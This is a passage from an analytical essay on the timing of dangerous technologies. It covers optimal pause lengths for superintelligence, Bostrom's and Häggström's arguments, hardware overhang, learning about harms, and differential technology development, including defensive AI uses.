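In the example this changes the best wait from 23.0 to 23.1 years. The simple rule is a poor approximation when the technology is very dangerous. If p is 90 percent and both k and h are 1 percent a year, the best wait is zero under the simple rule but 59 years under the exact formula, and waiting that long would raise the chance of survival from 10 to 28 percent. The simple rule gives too much weight to background risk because it counts the danger of dying during the wait in full, even though an immediate launch would probably have killed everyone.

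The best length of delay also depends on the background rate of risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50 percent and the total state risk from nature, nuclear war, climate change and so on at 0.003 percent a year. If safety work removed 2 percent of the remaining danger each year, which matches the paper's gain of one percentage point in the first year, the rule would give a wait of about 290 years. But the paper also adds up Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other future technologies, which come to about 8 percent this century. Spreading that risk evenly over the hundred years reduces the best wait to about 125 years.

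Neither figure is reliable as advice, because k won't stay constant for a century and may well change sharply when the technology is first built. Suppose safety improves by 2 percent a year while a technology is hypothetical, and by 50 percent a year for the first two years after somebody builds it. Starting from 10 percent, a ten-year delay before the invention lowers the transition risk to 8.2 percent and adds 1 percent of background risk. A two-year delay between invention and release lowers it to 3.7 percent and adds 0.2 percent. The shorter delay is far better because it comes when researchers can study the technology itself.

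### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom (2026) makes a detailed argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. A heart patient might wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

The paper considers only the interests of people alive today, whereas Bostrom's earlier work gave great weight to future generations. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

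In the first model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years equals about 40 expected years. This threshold depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

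The second model lets people wait while safety improves. Write m for the yearly death rate now (1/40), n for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r for the rate of safety progress. The wait that gives the living the most expected years is

T = ln(p(m + r) ÷ (m − n)) ÷ r

or zero if the logarithm is negative. Apart from the small correction n, this is the exact formula above with m in place of h. In other words, Bostrom's background risk is the ordinary risk of dying, which is 2.5 percent a year, or 25 times the 0.1 percent used earlier for the risk to civilization.

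If the initial risk is 10 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that substitution changes the best wait from 23 years, for someone minimizing the chance of catastrophe, to zero in Bostrom's formula. At the same rate of safety progress, the formula gives a best wait of about eight months for an initial risk of 20 percent and a little over nine years for 50 percent. If the initial risk is 50 percent but safety work removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is again to launch at once, because 2.5 percent of the living would die during a year of waiting and the risk would fall by only half a percentage point.

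Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people care less about years in the distant future, the 1,400-year gain is worth less and they should wait longer. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the nine-year wait becomes eleven. Assuming a better life after superintelligence shortens the wait, but only up to a limit. At that discount rate, with safety improving by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch if the risk were above 34 percent. Above that level, the main concern is reaching the future at all, and waiting improves the odds. The wait also gets somewhat longer if people are averse to gambling with their lives.

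#### Why the pause should come late

Bostrom's paper is most useful for judging delays in general where he drops the assumption that safety progress is steady. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, so progress is moderate. Once developers have the finished system, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. From that point, Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and finally a long period of very slow progress.

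In this model, the best pause often begins when the system is ready and lasts from a few months to a few years. If the decision-maker can also change how fast AGI arrives, it is often best to speed up the earlier phase and reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, AGI would arrive in five years by default, and the best choice is to launch after 1.3 years.

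A further model adds safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is and starts out treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Even so, the decision-maker does better by launching early after repeated passes and waiting after failures than by fixing a date in advance. Bostrom notes that this works only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

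If a month of work improves safety more after the system is finished than before, a late pause is more valuable than an early one, whether we count only people alive now or future people too. The length of the pause does depend on whose interests count, and so does the case for hurrying through the earlier phase, since the main reason to hurry is that people are dying. But the rapid safety progress once the system is finished is an assumption of the model. If researchers found the finished system harder to understand than its predecessors, or couldn't trust its help, a late pause would have less of an advantage. The developer would also have to keep a dangerous system secure throughout the pause.

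### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He accepts that Bostrom openly restricts the analysis to one moral view, but thinks this gives him deniability. If anyone objects to rushing towards superintelligence, Bostrom can say he was only working out what that view implies, while policymakers may take the conclusion literally. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later.

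Häggström also objects to measuring people's interests by how long and how well they live. Many people care about what happens after their death, and few would accept a substantial risk of human extinction for a chance of living a thousand years. Häggström considers it unacceptably paternalistic to say that they are confused about their own interests when the risk is as high as 95 percent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent to superintelligence, but he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper.

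Several commenters on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper similarly said that the choice of moral view determines the answer before the modelling starts. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethics and is therefore worth studying alone, as he had earlier studied the view that gives full weight to future people. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, which seems right.

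Even modest concern for future generations changes the results a lot. In Bostrom's second model, with a 10 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress, an immediate launch gives people alive today an expected 1,260 years each. If they gave up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait about six and a half years, which would halve the risk of extinction to 5 percent.

Another objection was that the paper considers too few ways for people to avoid dying. Medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, and some commenters suggested preserving people's brains until a safer technology could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would lengthen the optimal delay. But he was doubtful about preservation because hardly anybody signs up for it, and he pointed out that longevity medicine has advanced slowly. He does consider a medical breakthrough in the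 paper. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in fifty years, since most of them would live to see it. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so the main results probably overstate the harm of waiting.

One commenter pointed out that under the first model, which adds up expected years, a 97 percent chance that everybody dies counts the same as a certainty that 97 percent of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom does consider fairness, and concludes that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But that argument is about when to launch, and it doesn't answer the objection to sacrificing most people for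 the benefit of a few.

In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he had planned to include an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk, but that it might never get written. The simple rule above is a rough substitute, and it suggests that if safety keeps improving, someone who gives great weight to future generations should often wait decades in cases where launching now is optimal in Bostrom's model.

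### How a pause can backfire

The formulas treat the length of a delay as something one can simply choose. Bostrom warns that real attempts to pause AI may go wrong, and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

If a pause comes too early and people see no benefit from it, they may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. If campaigners fail to get the pause they called for and no disaster follows, the public may stop listening to them. Governments may also write rules that create paperwork without making anything safer, and staff who spend time on compliance have less time for safety research. In the formula, T rises while k falls.

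Work may also continue out of sight, in less careful countries or in military programmes exempt from the rules. Enforcing a worldwide pause could require a powerful control apparatus, which might push the world towards totalitarianism. A pause could also prolong the danger from existing AI systems. If it caused a recession, people might be more inclined to fight over what they have.

Some pauses might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into cold water. On the day of a planned launch, waiting one more day always looks attractive. The launch could keep being postponed if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since they personally gain from waiting. Competition would probably prevent this, so the danger is greatest when one government or international body controls the technology. A pause by a single leading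 developer is less likely to become permanent because it ends when a rival catches up.

Bostrom also lists benefits a campaign might have even if it fails, such as more money for safety research. He doesn't say how likely any of these outcomes are, so the list works best as a set of checks on a specific proposal.

#### Overhang

The most discussed way for a delay to backfire is an overhang. In AI, this is mainly a buildup of computer hardware and better algorithms. Bostrom fears that if both kept improving during a pause, progress afterwards would be explosive and riskier than steady development. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until someone could run superintelligence on an ordinary consumer device, at which point no government could control it.

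*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* presents the number of developers as a greater concern than the jump. While hardware is expensive, only a few large, visible laboratories could build a superintelligence, and they can afford safety teams. As hardware gets cheaper, small groups could too, which would intensify the race and make agreements harder. Large laboratories could prevent this by buying hardware early and building the first superintelligence themselves, but that would leave less time for safety research and might do net harm. The paper also discusses slowing hardware progress, though chip makers would probably resist.

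Neither source estimates how large an overhang would be. Its size would depend largely on what the pause covers. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, developers could buy eight times as much for the same money after six years. But a ban on training larger models would remove a reason to buy chips. If that lengthened the doubling time to four years, the increase would be less than threefold. A pause that also covered hardware and algorithms would leave an even smaller overhang, but it would be much harder to enforce.

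The danger the jump adds matters more than the size of the jump. If the transition risk is 10 percent, the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, and safety improves by 10 percent a year, a five-year pause lowers the transition risk to 6.1 percent. The overhang would have to make the launch more than 1.5 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. If safety improves by only 2 percent a year, the pause lowers the transition risk to 9 percent, and an overhang that made the launch 5 percent more dangerous would cancel the benefit. People who disagree about overhang can therefore still agree on a pause if they expect fast safety progress during it, but if progress is slow, even a small overhang is a serious objection.

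### Learning about harms before adoption

A delay can also be useful when nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous, because it may give people time to find out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the industries that adopted it won't be able to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

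People learn simply by watching. If there is going to be a disaster, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so every quiet year makes it less likely that there will be one at all. The estimated probability μ changes according to

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent.

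An industry should switch when the extra output it would get now is worth more than the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The least dangerous industries therefore go first, and adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. In the example, half of all adopters couldn't switch back, and yearly damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years.

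If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In this model, a better technology should be introduced more slowly because its potential harm grows along with its abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefit.

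Private firms adopt a technology too early because they don't bear all the harm they cause. They may also adopt it in the wrong industries first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxes that differ by industry or, if those are impractical, a temporary ban in the industries where the technology could do the most harm. Such a ban is more selective than a general pause because it lets people use the technology where mistakes would do little harm.

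The case for waiting rests on the assumption that people learn just as fast no matter how few industries adopt the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where the harm shows up only if people use the technology.

Gans's model has two periods. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 40 percent chance of causing damage of 3, and people value the second period at 90 percent of the first. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But if everyone adopts it, they find out whether it is harmful and can abandon it if it is. The 60 percent chance of a safe second period is worth 0.54 today, so adopting the technology gains 0.34 overall. Under these conditions, a delay would prevent people from learning whether the technology is harmful.

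If nobody can abandon the technology once they have adopted it, full adoption in the same example loses 0.38. Partial adoption can then be best. With a 35 percent chance of damage, the best choice is to adopt the technology at a little under half scale in the first period and expand only if nothing goes wrong. The table gives Gans's results for how the chance to learn changes early adoption, compared with when no learning is possible. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology without further information.

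| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

The kind of learning that is realistic varies by technology. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same after release. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A trial could show that students cheat with an AI chatbot but would miss how schools and students adapt over several years. Gans also notes that if we can limit the damage, it is less important to learn about it early by using the technology.

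These models concern harms that society survives, such as job losses, disinformation and cyberattacks. The argument for learning by doing does not apply if the first serious harm could be extinction, because nobody would be left to act on the lesson. It could still apply to weaker versions of the technology if their failures resemble those of stronger ones. "No news is good news" also has a limit, because a decade without harm is reassuring only if the harm would probably have appeared in that time. It is weak evidence against a danger that appears suddenly at a higher level of capability.

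### The benefits people go without

Delay also does harm that is separate from background risk, because people miss the technology's benefits while they wait. If a cancer treatment arrives ten years late, people die whom it would have saved, even if the delay doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. This is an upper limit on the lives a new technology could save each day, and most technologies would prevent only a tiny fraction of those deaths.

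Weighing the risk of catastrophe against the benefits lost by waiting requires deciding how bad a catastrophe is relative to ordinary losses. Someone who counts only the living might treat a 1 percent chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of 1 percent of people. If a technology would save one person in 10,000 each year, then each year of waiting does additional harm equal to a 0.01 percentage point increase in the chance of catastrophe. In the example with the 23-year wait, that shortens the best wait by one year. If the technology would save one person in 100 each year, the best wait falls to zero. For someone who also cares about future generations, extinction is far worse than the deaths of those now alive, so the lost benefits shorten the best wait much less.

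Some benefits lower the background risk, for example when a new technology helps detect pandemics. These belong in h, and counting them again as forgone benefits would overstate the losses from waiting. A delay that is clearly best on average can also harm some people much more than others. If a treatment arrives ten years late, a healthy 25-year-old loses little, but a patient who needs it this year may die.

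The prospect of regulation alone can cause losses. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability law. A government that announces a delay without saying which products it covers or what would end it may therefore also discourage work on safer versions.

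## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The two ways to shorten a protection gap are to delay the dangerous technology and to bring the protection forward. Differential technology development combines them.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the aim back to long before it had a name, to the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi during China's Warring States period. They tried to persuade rulers not to attack other states. They also developed and spread knowledge of siege defence and helped cities under attack. If enough cities could defend themselves, aggressive war would become impractical.

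### From Bostrom's 2002 definition to "risk-sensitive innovation"

Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could get offensive capabilities, since a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain.

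The paper treats an advance as neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country makes the advance and so adds to its lead over potential enemies. But most countries consider themselves responsible, so rivals could all use this exception to justify the same research.

Bostrom (2019) returned to the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and extended it to technologies that could devastate civilization without ending it. If protection can't arrive before the dangerous technology, he wants it to follow as soon as possible, so that the world can survive the interval through other countermeasures or luck.

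Other writers have broadened the idea beyond technology. Muehlhauser and Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress", which includes solving philosophical problems before building advanced AI. Convergence Analysis suggests the term "differential progress" for an even wider category that could include the spread of democracy. It also points out that reducing risk isn't always worth it. Slowing a technology that carries very little risk and would greatly improve people's lives would count as differential progress, but might still be a mistake.

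In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned Bostrom's idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. Efforts at responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. The preprint recommends looking at a whole portfolio of technologies, finding the ones that would reduce the risk from others, and changing their relative timing. *Science and Public Policy* published much the same proposal in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

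### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg gives the example of permissive action links, coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use. Defensive technologies reduce the harm a dangerous technology can do without changing it, as a vaccine does with a virus. Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk. For example, some researchers have proposed vaccines for wild animals that are carried by a live virus and spread from animal to animal. A delivery method that doesn't use a virus could protect the animals with less danger.

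The best time to develop a protective technology depends partly on what kind it is. Engineers often can't design a safety feature until they know what it has to fit. Researchers could develop a defence against a whole class of threats, such as a vaccine that works on many related viruses, years before any particular threat appears. A substitute should arrive before people have invested heavily in the dangerous option because, as Sandberg notes, the first technology in a field tends to attract investment and set the standards that later ones have to meet.

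The preprint's main example is low-emission energy. Solar power is a substitute for fossil fuels, and governments and companies funded it for decades while it was too expensive to compete. Sandberg describes Swanson's law, in which the price of a solar module falls by 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubles. After ten doublings, a module costs about 11 percent of the original price. Early buyers therefore helped solar power compete with coal sooner, even though their own panels replaced very little coal.

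In a forum summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and colleagues add that changing the timing can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Solar power supports this claim, but climate change is an unusually favorable case because its harm builds up over decades, so a substitute that arrives late still prevents much of it. A vaccine that arrives a year after an engineered pandemic begins would prevent much less of the harm.

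Substitutes have risks of their own. *The low‐carbon risk society* identifies twelve tradeoffs between one risk and another for each of solar energy, electric vehicles, and energy-saving building retrofits.

Sandberg also imagines histories in which technologies arrived in a different order. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, so the idea isn't far-fetched. In another example, space rockets come before nuclear weapons, and people settle other planets before a nuclear war can threaten them. This example is less convincing because a settlement that could survive without Earth would probably take far longer to build than the rockets or the bombs.

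### Estimating the protection gap

To apply the idea to a particular case:

1. Name the dangerous capability precisely. "Biotechnology" is too broad, but "the ability of a small group to make a pandemic virus" is specific enough.
2. Name what would protect against it, and estimate how much of the danger it would remove.
3. Estimate the protection gap. Count from the date when people who might misuse the capability can get it to the date when the protection is in use.
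4. Compare slowing the capability with speeding up the protection, allowing for the effect of each on the other.

In the third step, it is easy to count to the date when a safeguard is invented or ordered instead of the date when it is effectively in use. Sandberg says that the armed forces resented permissive action links and took many years to adopt them fully after the government required them. Officers may even have set the codes to all zeros. Counting to either of the earlier dates would have made the weapons seem secure long before they were.

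Suppose a dangerous capability arrives ten years before the protection against it, and the chance of catastrophe during that gap is 0.3 percent a year. Delaying the capability by three years while the protection stays on schedule shortens the gap to seven years and lowers the total risk by about 0.9 percentage points. Bringing the protection forward by three years lowers it by the same amount.

This assumes that changing when one technology arrives doesn't affect when the other does, but the two often share tools, researchers or underlying science. Bostrom compares inventions to balls in an urn, some of them joined by elastic bands, so that pulling one out drags others along. For example, cheaper DNA synthesis could help somebody make a dangerous virus, but vaccine researchers use it too. If a three-year delay in DNA synthesis sets the vaccine back by 1.8 years, the spillover is 60 percent.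 The gap then closes by only 1.2 years, and the delay removes about 0.36 percentage points of risk instead of the 0.9 it would remove if the vaccine stayed on schedule.

In general, if h is the yearly hazard during the gap, D is the length of the delay and s is the share of it that spills over to the protection, then

risk removed ≈ h × (1 − s) × D

This holds for small risks, as long as some of the gap remains. The same formula applies to speeding up the protection, where s is the share of the speed-up that spills over to the dangerous capability.

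| Action | Remaining gap | Change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the danger by 3 years, no spillover | 7 years | −0.9 |
| Delay the danger by 3 years, 60% spillover | 8.8 years | −0.36 |
| Delay the danger by 3 years, 100% spillover | 10 years | 0 |
| Delay the danger by 3 years, 130% spillover | 10.9 years | +0.27 |
| Speed up the protection by 3 years, 20% spillover | 7.6 years | −0.72 |

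At 60 percent spillover, a delay must last seven and a half years to achieve what a three-year delay would achieve with no spillover. People then miss the benefits of both technologies for longer. Spillover can exceed 100 percent if, for instance, a three-year pause drives researchers out of the field and the work on safeguards takes almost another year to recover after it ends.

#### Uncertain dates and partial protection

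The simple calculation treats the arrival dates as known. Suppose instead that the protection is equally likely to come two years before the dangerous capability or six years after it. On average it arrives two years late, but the expected gap is three years, because protection that comes early doesn't make up for protection that comes late. A three-year delay is longer than the average lag but only halves the expected gap, to a year and a half, because the protection would then arrive either five years early or three years late. At 0.3 percent a year, the delay removes 0.45 percentage points of risk and leaves 0.45.

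Protection may also be incomplete. If it lowers the yearly hazard from 0.3 to 0.1 percent, getting it three years sooner removes 0.6 percentage points of risk. But the remaining 0.1 percent a year would add up to a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe over the following century. In such a case, improving the protection matters much more than hurrying it. Bostrom similarly says that his principle doesn't solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or if attackers would still have the advantage once both technologies were mature.

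People may also respond to protection by taking more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* models a laboratory that chooses how much safety work to do and how far to push its technology after seeing how much safety work outsiders have done. More outside work can lead the laboratory to do less of its own, or to push further, so the overall effect on safety is unclear. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about the preprint, raises the same concern about countries. A country with good defences is less exposed to the consequences of risky development and might pursue it more aggressively, leaving others to bear the danger.

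### Whether to slow the danger or speed up the protection

Sandbrink and colleagues argue in their preprint that changing the order in which technologies arrive requires that someone can anticipate or identify their effects and that someone can influence the technologies' timing. They find that both are sometimes possible.

People have often failed to predict how a technology would be used. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to make surfaces that didn't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book to design stealth bombers. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier if the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, people could tell it would be more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much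 more energy than chemical ones. It also helps if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, since people can then learn from early versions.

Governments have greatly sped up some technologies. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by at least a decade, but both arose from superpower rivalry and took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. A protective technology is unlikely to get that much money. Smaller sums achieve the most in neglected fields, where the first studies often produce the largest gains in knowledge.

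Sandberg also borrows three conditions from Sarewitz and Nelson's work on when technology can fix a social problem. The technology should act directly on the cause, people should be able to agree on whether it is working, and research should build on a technical core that already exists. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences comes fairly close to meeting all three, whereas developing a trustworthy world government to prevent misuse would meet none. Screening blocks one route to a weapon, inspectors can test it by placing trial orders, and companies already do some of it.

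Public money should also fund protection that the market won't supply. Nielsen describes how aircraft makers learned from a series of crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet. The danger was obvious and fell on customers, so manufacturers had a strong incentive to fix it. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear, or is hard to measure. Many downstream risks have all three features.

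Speeding up a protective technology has the practical advantage that it doesn't need everyone's agreement, which Sandberg explains using the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten laboratories each decide independently whether to release a dangerous organism, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 65 percent, because holding it back requires all ten to judge correctly. A useful defence can go ahead if any one funder supports it. If ten funders each have only a 30 percent chance of recognizing a good project, the chance that at least one supports it is 97 percent, though the true figure would be lower because real funders share advisers and fashions.

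Delaying a dangerous technology makes more sense when few developers are involved. *Thinking Out Loud* quotes the preprint's warning that delay may be difficult unless a single actor or a small, coordinated group leads the field. Delay is also more attractive when the technology has few benefits. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear energy would compensate for this, and thinks the world would be better off if enrichment became harder.

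Delaying a dangerous technology and developing defenses against it often work well together. Powerful enough quantum computers will be able to break much of today's encryption, and Sandberg considers the development of encryption that can resist them a clear example of differential technology development. A delay in quantum computing would give organizations more time to switch. But someone can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists, so organizations must switch long before then to protect secrets that have to last for decades.

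### The difficulty of telling protective from dangerous

The discussion so far assumes that people can tell which technologies are protective, which Nielsen doubts. He grants that it is often fairly clear which existing technologies are protective, such as flame-retardant building materials. But the category is meant to guide long-run investment in new technologies, and he finds that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about those, each considering the answer obvious.

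A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter anyone from attacking first. Whether it makes the world safer may depend on the owner's institutions and military doctrine, and on how easily the same weapons could be used for a first strike.

Although a missile shield is designed for defence, it could make war more likely, because a country that can block retaliation has less to fear from starting one. Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme was supposed to protect the United States from long-range missiles, but many analysts argued that it would make an American first strike more likely. It might also have provoked the Soviet Union into acting rashly.

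Even vaccines can help an attacker. An army could vaccinate its own side, release a disease, and deny the vaccine to everyone else. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall, but can imagine exceptions, such as a vaccine that a state develops as part of a biological weapons programme.

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might limit global warming. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could also disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten many people's food supply. Nielsen's other disputed cases include brain-computer interfaces and surveillance, which Bostrom listed in 2002 as worth pursuing vigorously.

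#### Superintelligence as a protective technology

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting" because it could reduce a broad range of other threats. He expected it to speed up nanotechnology, shortening the period between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them.

Nielsen objects that if superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, it would make the situation worse. Suppose dangerous machines would otherwise arrive in ten years and defences in twenty. If superintelligence makes both kinds of research five times as fast, the machines arrive in two years and the defences in four, so the gap shrinks from ten years to two. But if it makes defensive research only one and a half times as fast, the machines still arrive in two years while the defences take a little over thirteen, and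 the gap grows to more than eleven years.

Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technology development. He wonders whether such judgements mostly reflect what people are worried about at the time, which in 2002 was more often nanotechnology than AI. But he also finds it plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies will prove essential. A careful critic can see the case for both answers, which is good evidence that the classification is hard.

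#### Judging applications and reassessing often

One reply is to judge particular applications instead of whole fields. Bostrom's 2019 advice on geoengineering takes this approach and is narrower than Nielsen's discussion suggests. Bostrom rejects forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate, but leaves open whether governments should study forms that only a large group of countries could use. The same approach would support vaccine research in general while rejecting a secret vaccine against a bioweapon.

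Sandbrink's doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), applies this approach to virology. It argues that oversight of individual high-risk projects misses the danger from a wider range of research that is less alarming but still open to misuse. Sandbrink proposes giving projects tiered scores for this danger and suggests that funders use the scores as a tiebreaker between borderline proposals. This would give researchers a reason to propose safer projects, and nobody would have to decide whether virology as a whole is protective.

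Judging applications works less well for nuclear forces, because the same missile both deters an attack and makes one possible. It may be more useful to look for changes that improve safety whether or not one approves of the arsenal, such as a lock against unauthorized launch.

Another reply is to reassess often, which Nielsen himself recommends. He wants independent evaluations from diverse sources, and suggests studying which past technologies had surprising consequences and perhaps using prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Reassessment is most useful for decisions that funders can reverse. They can stop paying for a missile shield, but they can't withdraw a published method for altering a virus, so they need to be more certain before funding that kind of research.

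The gap calculation is also still useful when the classification is in doubt. Suppose a funder is 70 percent sure that a project would shorten the gap by three years, and thinks that otherwise it would widen the gap by three years. At a hazard of 0.3 percent a year, the expected reduction in risk is 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36 percentage points. At 50 percent confidence, the expected reduction is zero. Nielsen's objection is therefore most serious for projects that are about as likely to widen the gap as to shorten it, and a funder who can't tell which is more likely should support something else.

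The unilateralist's curse makes this more pressing. If a protective project needs approval from only one of ten funders, so does a dangerous project that someone has mistaken for a protective one. A funder should at least find out why the other nine declined.

### Defensive acceleration and the choice of AI capabilities

Defensive acceleration, often shortened to def/acc or d/acc, puts most of the effort into developing protective technologies. *Beyond Defensive Technology* credits the idea to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who set it out in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. It appeals because people can start building defences without first getting every developer of a dangerous technology to agree to wait.

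*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers changing the order in which technologies arrive as a strategy for a world where governments regulate AI lightly, but leaves open whether it can prevent catastrophe. In that world, advanced capabilities eventually spread to many actors, including terrorists. Threats of retaliation may restrain states but wouldn't work against all of these actors, so the world would need a defence against each offensive technology. If there were ten such technologies, and each defence independently had a 95 percent chance of arriving in time, the chance that all ten did would be only about 60 percent.

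Spillover is a particular problem in AI because the same general abilities are useful for many purposes. Nielsen, like many others, argues that some AI safety work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may also advance its use for attack. Its example is tools that find flaws in software, which defenders can use to repair a program and criminals can use to break in. The report also mentions a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

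For software, the protection gap starts when attackers can find a flaw and ends when users have installed the repair. A better tool for finding flaws may widen the gap if attackers get it too and repairs are no faster, while a tool that writes, tests and distributes repairs narrows it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) prioritises AI tools that favour defenders in cybersecurity and faster repair of flaws, including in critical infrastructure. These priorities are more useful than a general goal of "AI for cybersecurity" because they specify which abilities should come first.

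Another option is to change the order in which people get access to a capability that already exists. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access and sets out three approaches, which are promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Suppose an AI system can find flaws that take defenders nine months to repair. Giving defenders the system six months before everyone else, rather than releasing it to all at once, would cut the time attackers have to exploit those flaws from nine months to three. The benefit depends on keeping the system from attackers for those six months and on defenders using that time to make repairs.

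## Who gets the technology first if one party waits

A developer can decide who gets access to a capability only while it is ahead of its rivals. Critics of delay therefore argue that if a careful developer waits, a worse one will catch up and introduce the technology instead. They are assuming a unilateral delay, in which one developer or country waits while its rivals continue. In a joint delay, all the developers able to reach the capability wait, so they need not reach it in a different order.

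People often make this argument in debates about AI. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House adviser David Sacks said the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

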